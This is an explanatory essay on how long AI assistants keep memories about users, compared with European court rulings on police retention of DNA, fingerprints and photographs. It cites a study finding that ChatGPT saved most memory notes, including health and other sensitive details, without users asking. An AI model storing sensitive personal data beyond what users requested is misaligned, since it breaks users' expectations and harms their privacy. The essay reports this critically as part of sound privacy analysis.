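# How long AI assistants should keep memories about their users: retention limits, deletion and the precedent of police biometric records

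## What assistant memory is, and why police biometric records are a useful comparison

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. AI assistants here are chat programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that run on large language models. For example, someone who mentions a nut allergy in March can ask for a cake recipe in June and get one without almonds. The feature is now common. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in five commercial assistants, lists seven products that have it, and only Mistral's leaves it off by default.

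These products mostly lack a retention period, a time after which a record must be deleted unless a stated reason extends it. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, and Jarin and colleagues warn that unclear retention periods let sensitive details persist indefinitely. Nobody has much experience of setting a retention period for assistant memory. But police forces also hold lasting personal records, including the DNA, fingerprints and photographs of people who were never convicted, and judges and legislators have already had to decide how long the police may keep them.

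### How one chat reaches the next

A language model does not change when someone chats with it, so it keeps nothing from the chat afterwards. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Each reply then comes from those weights and the prompt, which is the user's latest message plus all the text the software sends with it. To carry information over between chats, the company has to store it outside the model, normally as text in a database, and add the relevant parts to the prompt of a later chat.

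The first version of ChatGPT's memory was very simple. The programmer Simon Willison worked out how it operated within a day of the announcement and explained it in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024). OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio" and described it in the instructions at the top of every conversation. The model could send that tool a short note about the user, and OpenAI's software stored the note and added it to the model's input in future conversations. In OpenAI's example, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

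A list of short notes fits into a prompt, but years of conversation do not, so the software has to select what to include. It can search the history for relevant passages. A common method turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the new question. The software can also summarize the whole history beforehand and insert the summary every time. In 2025 Willison first guessed that ChatGPT searched, then concluded from an investigation by Johann Rehberger that it used a summary. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes this summary as a file that is added to every new chat. According to OpenAI's current help article, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the software looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

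The user does not see any of this happen. Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. The picture it returned had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives. ChatGPT explained that Willison had mentioned being there before. The same stored fact spoiled a more serious test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken. Willison realised that the answer was already available from earlier chats.

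### Four kinds of memory

A saved memory is a separate note about the user. Sometimes the user asks for it ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), but usually the assistant writes it unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 such notes, donated by ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European data protection law. A search of the message before each note for words like "remember", "store" or "note that" found a request in only 84 cases, about 4%. A word search will miss requests in unusual phrasing, but it would have to miss a great many before most notes turned out to be requested. Saved memories have the advantage of forming a list that users can read and remove entries from.

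When an assistant reuses past chats, it draws on the transcripts themselves rather than a separate note. The company already keeps these transcripts so that users can scroll back through old conversations. OpenAI treats the two stores as independent, so deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the old transcript, and saved memories remain when a user turns off the use of chat history.

Derived memory is a summary, inference or numerical index that the system made from what the user said. The user did not write it and may never have seen it. Willison used a prompt that makes ChatGPT print its summary of the user, and got back several paragraphs on software interests, a remark about a fondness for pelicans, and some statistics, including average message length and the share of recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality". One sentence in such a summary may draw on a dozen chats,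 and each of those chats may contribute to several sentences, so it is hard to trace where a single disclosure ended up. OpenAI describes the summary it displays as a high-level view that may omit details, and Jarin and colleagues accordingly distinguish visible memory, which users can open, from internal memory, which may stay hidden.

The boundary with saved memories is blurry in practice. Dash and colleagues give the example of a saved note that the user has a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. The user might have said exactly that, or the assistant could equally have inferred it from a long conversation about a job offer. The note looks the same either way.

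The last kind is information that a model has absorbed into its weights. OpenAI may use both the chats and the remembered information of personal accounts to improve its models, if the user has left the relevant setting on. Training on a text slightly adjusts the weights, and models can memorise some of their training data well enough that researchers have extracted it word for word. A fact in the weights has no database entry or link to an account. To remove it, a company must retrain the model without the data or try "unlearning", a family of methods that alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, warns in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model".

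### From a list of notes to an agent with a mailbox

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced on 13 February that the company was testing saved memories with a small portion of users. OpenAI dates the proper launch to April of that year. On 10 April 2025 it let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations, first for paying subscribers and then, in June, in a lighter version for free users. Willison objected that the new feature took away the control users had when they could browse their saved memories and delete the unhelpful ones.

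The 2025 change also introduced the background process that creates derived memories. In this process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", software goes through many conversations and rewrites a running account of the user. At first it supplemented the saved notes. In 2026 OpenAI built a new memory system on top of it, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents this as a fix for notes that go stale. Under the old system, ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who had long since flown home. The new system changes the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is clearly better for restaurant recommendations, but it is also a decision about retention, because the system detects that the reason for the entry has passed and still keeps the entry in corrected form.

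The agents released in late 2026 gave assistants access to more information about people. An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks over days or weeks without waiting for each message. OpenAI launched personal agents named dots on 29 September. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese text of OpenAI's launch post, they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learn the user's preferences and ways of thinking while working with them. *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* (Voorhees, 2026) reported that the company added plugins for Apple's iCloud calendar and mail a month later. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, promising in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "find ways to help before you ask". Before these agents, most of what an assistant could store about a person was what that person had typed or uploaded.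 A mailbox also contains what other people wrote, and a calendar shows who met whom.

Agents also store things that people wouldn't usually call memories. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "persistent state", which includes permissions, passwords and access tokens, lists of unfinished tasks, and records of what the agent has promised to do. A stored access token can still open an account long after the user meant the access to end. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have put much more effort into accumulating and retrieving such state than into governing it or giving it up.

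### The problem the police had first

When police in England and Wales arrest someone, they can take fingerprints, a photograph and a mouth swab. A laboratory uses the swab to make a DNA profile, a string of numbers that a computer can compare with traces from crime scenes. The initial purpose is to find out whether the person committed the offence. But for much of the 2000s, the law let police keep the fingerprints and DNA indefinitely, even if the prosecutor dropped the case or a jury acquitted the person. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against keeping the records in this way in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, although the police had taken them lawfully.

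Assistant memory raises the same question of how long a lawful collection justifies continued storage. Suppose a man pastes a hospital letter into a chat to get help with an insurance claim. The assistant drafts the claim, the insurer pays, and two years later a note of the diagnosis is still on file. He gave the information freely, and the company used it for what he wanted. Jarin and colleagues built their audit around cases like this, in which people disclose something to complete an immediate task and don't expect the assistant to store it. They acknowledge that other users share personal details so that the assistant will know them better, and for those users the purpose has no obvious end.

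Whoever holds the records also has a standing reason to keep them, because they might be useful later. A fingerprint may help solve a future burglary, and a diagnosis that a user mentioned to an assistant may improve its answer to a later question. Almost any record about a person might be useful someday, so if that were enough to justify keeping it, almost nothing would be deleted.

### Three things "delete" can mean

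A time limit is useful only if the record is actually removed when the limit expires, and "delete" can mean at least three different operations.

Suppression means telling a system not to mention or use a record that it still holds. For example, ChatGPT's memory summary has a "Don't mention this again" option, which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. If it works, the user stops hearing about the subject, so the system appears to have forgotten it.

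Logical deletion removes a record from a system's live view, but copies may remain in files, backups or derived memories. If a woman deletes a ChatGPT conversation about her divorce, it disappears from her history, but any saved memory ChatGPT made from it can survive and turn up in a later conversation. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Ding and colleagues call this kind of forgetting in agents generally "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", because the software no longer finds the record where it used to look.

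Erasure makes a record, and whatever the system derived from it, unrecoverable. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) shows how much this requires with a small example. A user mentions owning three bicycles and later reports buying a fourth. The assistant congratulates the user and repeats the new total. Unrelated matters also come up, including the contact details of a tourism board. The user then asks the assistant to forget the fourth bicycle and keep everything else. Erasure has to remove the user's message about the fourth bicycle, the assistant's reply (which contains the same fact) and any influence the two had on what the system stored later. It also has to leave the records of the three bicycles and the tourism board intact.

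Ramesh judges an edited memory by comparing it with one rebuilt from the same conversation without that exchange. Ramesh also tested an edit that needs less computation on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. This edit excluded only the stored entries belonging to the exchange, and the model then revealed fewer deleted answers than when it was simply told to forget. An attacker could still tell that the memory had once held some of the records, because later entries carried traces of them. Even the full rebuild changes only the memory that the model computes from the conversation. The readable transcript and any copies in logs or other databases must be handled separately. If the user had mentioned the fourth bicycle again in a later message, the rebuild would also keep that mention.

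### The order of work

Anyone who has to write a retention rule for assistant memory, or judge one that a company has written, can take the job in this order, checking at each step whether the answer that courts and legislators reached for police records still fits:

1. List what the assistant keeps, where each item sits, and how long it stays there now.
2. Apply the test of proportionality, the requirement that an interference with a right be no greater than its legitimate aim justifies. Courts developed the relevant case law against the state, so its use against a private company needs an argument of its own.
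3. Set the time limits, along with the grounds on which someone may extend them, and decide what happens to backups and other copies that outlive a deletion request.
4. Erase the record together with the summaries, inferences and indexes that came from it.
5. Check the result by trying to get the information back.

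## Listing what an assistant keeps and for how long

A company that wants to delete health information after a year first has to know where the health information is. One remark to an assistant can end up in eight or nine places with different lifetimes, so the inventory needs a row for each copy and not just for each fact. A useful row records:

- where the copy sits and which company controls it
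- whether the user wrote it, the assistant wrote it unprompted, or software derived it from something else
- what happens to it if the user does nothing
- which control removes it, and what that control leaves behind
- how long the company then takes to clear it from its own storage
- whether the software could rebuild it from another copy

### One diagnosis in ChatGPT

Suppose a woman learns that she has epilepsy and asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager about changing her shifts. She uploads a letter from the clinic, and she has already connected her Gmail account. ChatGPT drafts the email and she sends it.

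The transcript now contains the diagnosis at least twice, in her message and in the draft. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat, archived or not, stays on the account until the user deletes it. ChatGPT can also save the clinic's letter in Library, its file store, and that copy remains even if she deletes the chat.

ChatGPT may also have written a saved memory, such as "Has epilepsy and wants day shifts", which she would have to delete separately. Its running summary of her might include the diagnosis, or only something related, such as a need for regular sleep, which she would miss if she searched for "epilepsy". She can't rely on the summary she sees anyway, because the *FORGETMENOT* audit found visible memory incomplete. If the software searches old chats through an index, the index also has entries for this chat. OpenAI's retention article gives no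 separate period for an index, so whoever draws up the inventory will have to ask OpenAI.

The email itself is in her Sent folder and her manager's inbox. OpenAI has no control over the manager's copy, but her copy matters because OpenAI lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can draw on. Even if she deleted the chat, the file and the note, ChatGPT could still find the diagnosis in her mail. Disconnecting Gmail prevents this, but it doesn't change past conversations that already used her mail.

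Remembered details can also leave the company. ChatGPT may use them to write better web searches, and OpenAI's example is using someone's dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. If the woman later asks for a swimming pool with good supervision, a query that mentions epilepsy might well get better results, but it would also disclose her condition to the search provider.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days. In workplace accounts, OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days. Copies that a company keeps for safety, human review, training or a court can last much longer than these ordinary periods.

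Deleted memories can also come back. ChatGPT has an option that deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off. If the woman uses it and turns memory on again a month later, her old chats are still there, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them. Similarly, Google says Gemini users who want to remove something that came from a connected app have to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, since Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place.

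She could have avoided most of this with a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat creates no memories while it remains temporary, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. But she would have had to choose this option when she opened the chat, while she was thinking about her shifts rather than data retention.

### The ordinary terms of five assistants

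The table gives the terms for personal accounts in autumn 2026, plus the workplace version of Copilot, for which Microsoft publishes more detailed rules. Claude's terms come mainly from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Gemini's from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and help pages. Microsoft and Meta spread their terms over several help articles. "Not given" means that the company's help article on the feature doesn't include this information.

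| Assistant | Memory by default | End date if the user does nothing | What survives deleting a chat | What the memory controls do | Time to clear back-end storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | None for chats or saved memories | Saved memories made from it; files in Library | Deleting a saved memory leaves the chat. Turning off chat history leaves saved memories and chats | Chats: within 30 days. Memory drawn from chats: within 30 days of turning chat history off |
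| Claude | On, except for sensitive topics | Not given | Memory entries made from it | Pausing keeps all entries; resetting deletes them all. Users can also delete single entries | Anthropic clears chats within 30 days |
| Gemini | On at its UK launch | Activity: 18 months. Memory summary: not given. Saved instructions: none | Public links to the chat; Gems (customised versions of Gemini) | Users can edit or delete what is in the summary, or turn it off | Google generally takes about two months, and up to six for encrypted backups |
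| Copilot, personal | Not given | Not given for the new app | Not given | Turning memory off leaves saved memories; a separate button deletes them | Not given |
| Copilot, work | On | None for saved memories | Saved memories made from it | Turning memory off leaves saved memories but removes details drawn from chats | Microsoft clears details drawn from chats 7 to 30 days after the relevant deletion or switch-off |
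| Meta AI | Saves details automatically | Not given | Public posts | Meta AI may still mention a deleted detail that came up recently | Not given |

Only Gemini has a clear automatic end date for ordinary chats. Microsoft stores conversations for 18 months by default in the older Copilot app, but it replaced that app in August 2026, and the privacy article for the new one lists no retention period. With the other assistants, users mostly have to delete things themselves, which is hard when they may not know that a note exists.

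In 2026, Anthropic changed what happens to Claude's memory when a user deletes a chat. The older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, combines past conversations into a single summary and updates it every 24 hours. When a user deletes a conversation, its content drops out of the summary. The new version writes separate entries during the chat, sorted by topic, and keeps them even if the user deletes that chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* emphasises that users can read, edit and delete each entry, which is an improvement over a long summary. But users who learned the old rule may delete a chat and wrongly believe that the memory is gone too. Anthropic's help article also states that all memory follows the existing retention policies for chats, which seems inconsistent with keeping entries after their chats are deleted.

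Workplace Copilot has the same gap on a larger scale. Microsoft gives the example of an employer that sets a policy to delete Copilot chats after three months. Copilot's memories about employees still remain in a hidden folder in each person's mailbox, and Microsoft says administrators have no control that enforces a retention period on them. An organisation could therefore follow its retention schedule carefully and still hold what its employees told Copilot years ago. Microsoft describes the feature as a preview, so this may change.

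Microsoft handles derived memory better. Once a user has deleted every chat in which a piece of information appeared, Copilot has seven days to remove all traces of it from the details it drew from chat history. If the user turns off the chat history control, all such details are cleared after 30 days. A retention schedule could adopt the seven-day rule almost as it stands, because the rule ties deletion of the derived copy to deletion of its sources and sets a deadline, but the user still has to find every chat that contained the information.

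### Whether Gemini's 18 months covers its memory summary

Google keeps "Gemini Apps activity" for 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google defines this activity as the user's chats and what they share with Gemini, along with recordings, feedback, location and similar data. The definition doesn't mention the memory summary, which Google describes under a separate setting. There, Google tells users they can add, correct or delete details or turn the summary off, but it gives no end date.

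A chat's expiry might still remove details from the summary indirectly. Gemini generates "personalised insights" from the chats in a user's activity, and Google advises people who want to stop personalisation based on a past chat to delete that chat. Google does not explain whether Gemini regularly rebuilds the summary from the remaining activity or only amends the existing one. Rebuilding would remove a diagnosis soon after the chat expired, while amending could leave it there indefinitely. A detail that the user typed directly into the summary may have no source chat to expire.

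The inventory should therefore list 18 months for Gemini activity and "no stated end date" for the summary. Instructions that a user asks Gemini to keep need their own row because they stay until the user deletes them. Google calls these "Instructions for Gemini" or, in some regions, "Saved info".

The default setting also needs checking in each country. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* said that Memory would be on by default, but the October 2026 privacy notice lists Memory among the features for which Google relies on the user's consent under EU and UK law. Google may have changed the default between the two documents, or they may contradict each other.

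### What assistants write down unprompted

The companies differ most in how they treat sensitive subjects. By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar topics out of Claude's memory. The first time Claude declines to save something on such a topic, it offers the user a setting to allow it. Even on request, Claude never saves certain information, including criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers. Under the default, the woman's epilepsy would probably stay out of Claude's memory, but it would still be in the transcript, which Claude can search on paid plans. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats for personalisation. Meta says that "certain topics" may require an explicit request, but doesn't name them.

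Written policies are a weak guide to what an assistant has stored. The best evidence comes from the 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined. They recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly all of them lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men. The researchers searched each person's exported data for the confirmations that ChatGPT's memory tool leaves when it saves a memory, then traced each one back to the memory and the user's message just before it. They found memories for 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 each.

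The researchers' word search found only 84 requests, which leaves 96% of the notes unprompted. It found none from 40 of the 65 people.

Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to classify the notes according to definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The model found personal data in 575 notes (28%) and special category data in 151 (7%). Special category data is information such as health, religion and sexual orientation, which the law protects more strictly. Health information was the most common type, appearing in the notes of 35% of the people.

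OpenAI said in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. But at least 67 notes containing special category data were ones nobody had asked for, even assuming that all 84 requested notes contained such data.

These counts are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average, so the true share of special category data could be well above or below 7%. The participants also volunteered their chat histories. People who had told ChatGPT their most private troubles were perhaps less likely to volunteer, in which case the sample would understate how sensitive ordinary use is.

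The 28% figure is almost certainly too low under the legal definition. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so even a note that someone prefers short answers qualifies when it is attached to their account. GPT-4o seems to have picked out notes that looked identifying or revealing on their own. Anyone compiling an inventory should treat every entry as personal data and use the study to judge how many are likely to be sensitive.

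Legal categories also miss some notes that people might not want anyone to keep. For example, a note that someone wants to leave their job isn't special category data, but an employer would be very interested in it. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o found something about the user's state of mind in 52% of the notes, usually a wish or a goal and sometimes an emotion or a belief. Its labels in this analysis matched the researchers' own 93% of the time.

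Dash and colleagues also judged 84% of the notes to be directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% are a reason to record in the inventory how each entry was made, because a user who deletes every chat that mentions a subject may not think to look for a note that goes beyond what they wrote.

### Copies that belong to someone else or move

Some of what an assistant keeps is about people who don't use it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), which announces the company's personal agent, promises that Muse will remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. This is useful for the host, but a dietary restriction can reveal an illness or a religion, and the friend has no settings page on which to delete it. The inventory therefore needs a column for whom each entry is about.

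Users can also copy memories from one company's assistant to another's. Anthropic lets people export Claude's memory and import memories from other assistants, and Google accepts imports into Gemini. Google says imported memories go into the user's Gemini activity, so a note that had no end date at the first company gets an 18-month limit at Google. The first company keeps the original until the user deletes it.

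Sometimes the company moves the copies itself. When Microsoft replaced the Copilot app for personal accounts in August 2026, it moved users' chats into the new app, merged them with chats from a second app for people who had used both, and transferred files to OneDrive, its cloud storage service. By September, an inventory made in July would have listed those files in the wrong place. Every row should therefore show when someone last checked it, and the company should check again whenever it redesigns the product.

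## The test courts apply to records of people never convicted

An inventory tells a company what it holds, but the company still has to work out what it may go on holding. For police records in Europe, judges decide this under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and a public authority may interfere with them only on certain conditions. Peterson (2010), in *S. v. United Kingdom*, a law journal's note on the leading case, explains how the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg turns those conditions into a series of questions:

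1. Does keeping the record interfere with the person's private life at all?
2. Does the interference have a basis in law, with protection against arbitrary use?
3. Does it pursue an aim that Article 8 lists, such as preventing crime or protecting health?
4. Is it "necessary in a democratic society"? It has to meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim.

If keeping the record doesn't interfere with private life, the complaint fails. If it does, the state has to satisfy all three remaining conditions. States have had little trouble showing that they keep fingerprints to catch criminals, so courts decided the cases below mostly on proportionality.

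### Two cases that ended on the same day

*Grand Chamber Judgment S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights' official summary of the case, describes how police arrested S., an eleven-year-old Sheffield boy, in January 2001 and charged him with attempted robbery. In March police arrested Michael Marper, who was in his late thirties, and charged him with harassing his partner. They took fingerprints and DNA from both. On 14 June a court acquitted S., and the case against Marper ended the same day because the couple had reconciled. Both asked the police to destroy the fingerprints, samples and DNA profiles, and the police refused.

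According to *Case of Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), until 11 May 2001 the police had to destroy a DNA sample as soon as practicable after a case ended. A rule that took effect that day allowed indefinite storage for anyone they had suspected of a recordable offence, broadly one that can lead to prison. The older rule did not require the police to destroy the profile they had made from the sample. An AI assistant leaves a similar gap if it deletes a chat but keeps the summary it made from it.

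### Why storage alone interferes with private life

S. and Marper lost in every British court, ending in 2004 with the House of Lords, then the highest. Lord Steyn, who gave the lead judgment, thought that simply keeping the material did not interfere with private life, and that any interference would be modest. This view is defensible, because a DNA profile has no effect on someone's daily life until a trace from a crime scene matches it, and for most law-abiding people that will never happen. Baroness Hale disagreed with him about the interference, saying that almost nothing is more personal than information about someone's genetic make-up.

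The European Court of Human Rights held that keeping any of the three kinds of record was an interference, for a different reason in each case. A cell sample contains health information and a genetic code that also matters to the person's relatives. A DNA profile contains much less, but the police can use it to look for relatives and to draw inferences about ethnic origin. Fingerprints don't reveal relatives or ethnic origin, but they identify a person uniquely, and the British police meant to keep them permanently in a national database and search them by computer.

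The judges in *S. and Marper* also considered how the police might conceivably use the samples in the future. Peterson notes that they expressly relied on the court's reasoning about cell material in *Van der Velden v. Netherlands*, an earlier case about a convicted bank robber. They departed from *Kinnunen v. Finland*, a 1996 decision in which the former European Commission of Human Rights had found no interference when police kept an acquitted man's fingerprints and photographs.

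The European Court of Human Rights did not rule on photographs until 2020, when it decided the case of Fergus Gaughran, a man from Northern Ireland whom police had photographed on his arrest in 2008. The UK Supreme Court had been reassured that his picture sat on a standalone police database that could not match faces. But police could upload pictures from that database to the Police National Database, which could match faces. By July 2016 the national database held more than 19 million custody images, over 16 million of them searchable with facial recognition software. The European Court therefore had no doubt that taking and keeping the photograph interfered with Gaughran's private life.

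The photograph had become more intrusive, although nobody had altered it, because the police had better software to search it with. Old chat transcripts can become more intrusive in the same way. In 2023, a ChatGPT user could only scroll back to an old conversation. Once OpenAI let the assistant refer to past chats, it could use that conversation in later answers.

### What made the British scheme "blanket and indiscriminate"

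The court accepted that the scheme had a basis in British law, although the law was vague about how the police should store and use the records. It also accepted that the scheme had a legitimate aim, detecting and preventing crime. But as the court explained in Gaughran's case, police keep the records for a broader purpose than the one they took them for. They keep them to help identify people who may offend in the future, and that purpose needs its own justification.

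The House of Lords had thought the justification easily strong enough. Peterson lists Lord Steyn's five reasons: the police used the material only to detect, investigate and prosecute crime; it was useless without a fingerprint or sample from a crime scene to compare it with; nobody would make the fingerprints public; an untrained person could not identify anyone from the material; and the larger database gave the police enormous advantages against serious crime. The fourth reason would not apply to an AI company's memories of its users, since anyone can understand a note that a user has epilepsy.

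Lord Steyn also cited figures showing that police had linked about 6,000 DNA profiles to material from other crime scenes, including those of 53 murders and 94 rapes. The old rule would have required police to destroy those profiles. The Strasbourg judges did not dismiss these substantial benefits. But the figures are for links, not convictions, and they don't include how long after the original arrest each link was made. If most were made within three years, the figures would support a three-year limit about as well as they support keeping everyone's profile forever.

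The European Court of Human Rights objected that the police could keep the records indefinitely, regardless of the seriousness of the suspected offence or the suspect's age, so they could treat an eleven-year-old like an adult. An acquitted person had little chance of getting the records removed, and no independent body reviewed refusals against defined criteria. The judges called these powers "blanket and indiscriminate" and held unanimously that they failed to strike a fair balance.

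The court gave heavy weight to the comparison with other countries. It allows national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation, but less when most European states have settled on the same answer. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be alone in Europe in letting police keep any suspect's fingerprints and DNA indefinitely. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and only for violent or sexual offences. The British government replied that it was ahead of other states in using DNA. The court answered that a state claiming to be a pioneer in new technology has a special responsibility to get the balance right.

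The judges were also worried about stigma. Someone who has been acquitted is entitled to the presumption of innocence, yet the police kept that person's records on the same terms as a convicted burglar's, while people who had never been suspected had no such records. The court accepted that storing a profile is different from accusing someone, but thought that acquitted people would reasonably feel that the state did not regard them as innocent, and that this could be especially harmful to children. Peterson cites press reports that about 850,000 of the 4.5 million people in the database had no conviction.

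Peterson makes a fair criticism of the judgment. The judges relied on a European consensus about DNA, but applied the same conclusion to fingerprints without properly considering whether the lesser intrusion might be easier to justify. A survey in the Gaughran judgment later provided some of the missing evidence on fingerprints. Of 31 European states, 21 set time limits on keeping them and only two kept them indefinitely. But those figures are for convicted people, so they are only indirect evidence about people who were never convicted.

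### Convicted people, and people the police only suspected

The ruling soon helped people outside Britain. Inimõigustegiid's *M.K. v. France*, an entry in an Estonian human rights guide, describes a man whom French police suspected of a minor theft. They put his fingerprints and photographs in a national database, and the authorities decided not to prosecute him. He repeatedly asked for deletion, but prosecutors and judges refused without a hearing. In 2013 the Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 8.

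In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), police had kept written notes on John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner with no convictions who often went to demonstrations. The European Court of Human Rights again found a violation. This is probably the closest of these cases to assistant memory, because the police had accumulated readable notes about what a man did and believed. In Gaughran's case, the court took two principles from Catt's. Judges should examine obscure powers especially carefully when the technology is becoming more sophisticated, and safeguards become decisive when a state gives itself the power to keep records indefinitely.

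Gaughran himself had a conviction for driving with excess alcohol. He pleaded guilty, and a court fined him £50 and banned him from driving for a year. The conviction became spent after five years, so he could generally decline to disclose it. The police destroyed his DNA sample in 2015 but intended to keep the profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely.

The High Court in Northern Ireland gave eleven reasons for letting the police keep the records indefinitely. Any record-keeper might make some of the same arguments today. The court said that any time limit is somewhat arbitrary, because it is hard to explain why one period is better than another. It also said that setting different periods for different offences would create administrative work, and that the person would gain little beyond knowing that the record was gone. The Supreme Court agreed with all eleven reasons. Lord Kerr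 dissented, arguing that the police could easily have excluded less serious offences, graded the periods by seriousness and allowed people to apply for removal. He also found no evidence that anyone had considered whether the police needed to keep all these records forever.

The European Court of Human Rights sided with Gaughran but did not adopt Lord Kerr's whole approach, accepting that a scheme can be proportionate even if a less restrictive one was available. This scheme failed because the police kept the records without regard to the seriousness of the offence or any continuing need for them, and Gaughran had no real way to ask for a review. Police could delete records only in exceptional circumstances, which made the review "so narrow as to be almost hypothetical".

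The government had also argued that keeping more data prevents more crime. The court replied that, for a scheme with no time limit, this argument would justify storing information on the whole population and their dead relatives. The government's own statistics also weakened its case, because they showed that reconvictions tended to come within one or two years. That supports keeping a record for a few years after an offence much more than it supports keeping it for fifty.

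*Peruzzo and Martens* (2013) showed that a state can keep DNA profiles for a very long time without violating Article 8. Inimõigustegiid's *Peruzzo and Martens v. Germany* explains that German courts could order a DNA sample only from someone who had committed an offence of considerable significance and was likely to reoffend. Both applicants had repeated convictions for serious offences. German law set no final date for deleting their profiles, but the Federal Criminal Office had to check at least every ten years whether it still needed them. The Strasbourg court rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded, so it never reached a full hearing.

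A power to delete records is not enough without rules for using it. In *Trajkovski and Chipovski v. North Macedonia*, which the court decided on the same day as Gaughran's case, the police could remove people from their registers, but the law set no conditions or procedure for doing so. The court found a violation there too.

### Whether regular review can replace an end date

The European Union's Court of Justice has dealt with this question more directly, when interpreting a 2016 directive on how police handle personal data. The directive requires states to set appropriate time limits for erasing data or for periodically reviewing whether the police still need it. It allows police to process biometric and genetic data, and data about health, religion and political opinions, only where strictly necessary.

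*Judgment of the Court in Case C-118/22* (2024), the Court of Justice's press release, concerns a Bulgarian who received a one-year suspended sentence for failing to tell the truth as a witness. After legal rehabilitation cleared the conviction from his criminal record, he asked the police to delete his entry, but Bulgarian law allowed them to keep it until he died. The court ruled that states may not apply this rule to everyone convicted of an intentional offence, because they do not all present the same risk. The police must periodically review whether they still need the data, and the person must have a right to have the data erased when it is no longer needed.

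In *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), the Court of Justice considered a Czech scheme with no maximum retention period. Police had taken fingerprints, photographs and DNA from a public official over his objections, and a court later convicted him of offences including misconduct in public office. Czech law required the police to check at least every three years whether they still needed the data. The Court of Justice held that a state need not set a maximum period if it sets appropriate times for review and the police assess at each review whether keeping the data is strictly necessary. It left the Czech court to decide whether three years was appropriate.

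Comparing the schemes shows that having an end date did not decide the outcome:

| Case | Person | End date | Review or removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. and Marper, 2008 | Acquitted boy; man whose case ended without a verdict | None | Removal rarely possible | Violation |
| Peruzzo and Martens, 2013 | Men with repeated serious convictions | None | Review at least every ten years | Complaint rejected |
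| Aycaguer v. France, 2017 | Man with a minor conviction | 40 years | No way to request deletion | Violation |
| Gaughran, 2020 | Man with a drink-driving conviction | None | Almost no real review | Violation |
| C-118/22, 2024 | Man convicted over false testimony | Death | No required review or right to erasure | Contrary to EU law |
| C-57/23 (JH), 2025 | Convicted official | None | Review at least every three years | Permitted on conditions |

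Under EU law, regular review can replace a fixed maximum retention period. In *ECJ*, an article on the Czech case, Wahl (2026) describes the ruling as permitting indefinite storage if it is strictly necessary and the police review it regularly. The Court of Justice distinguished storage with no stated maximum from storage without limit. In practice, that difference depends on the review, because if the police renew every record every three years without much thought, they never delete anything.

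The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if a change in someone's criminal status affects the reason for keeping their data, the police must review the record within a reasonable time, without waiting for the next scheduled review. The police may use internal rules to decide whether to keep the data, but if someone challenges the decision, they cannot rely on unpublished rules as proof that they complied with the law. They have to show the national court that keeping the data was strictly necessary. Even if the review period turns out to be too long, the police need not erase data that they can show is still strictly necessary.

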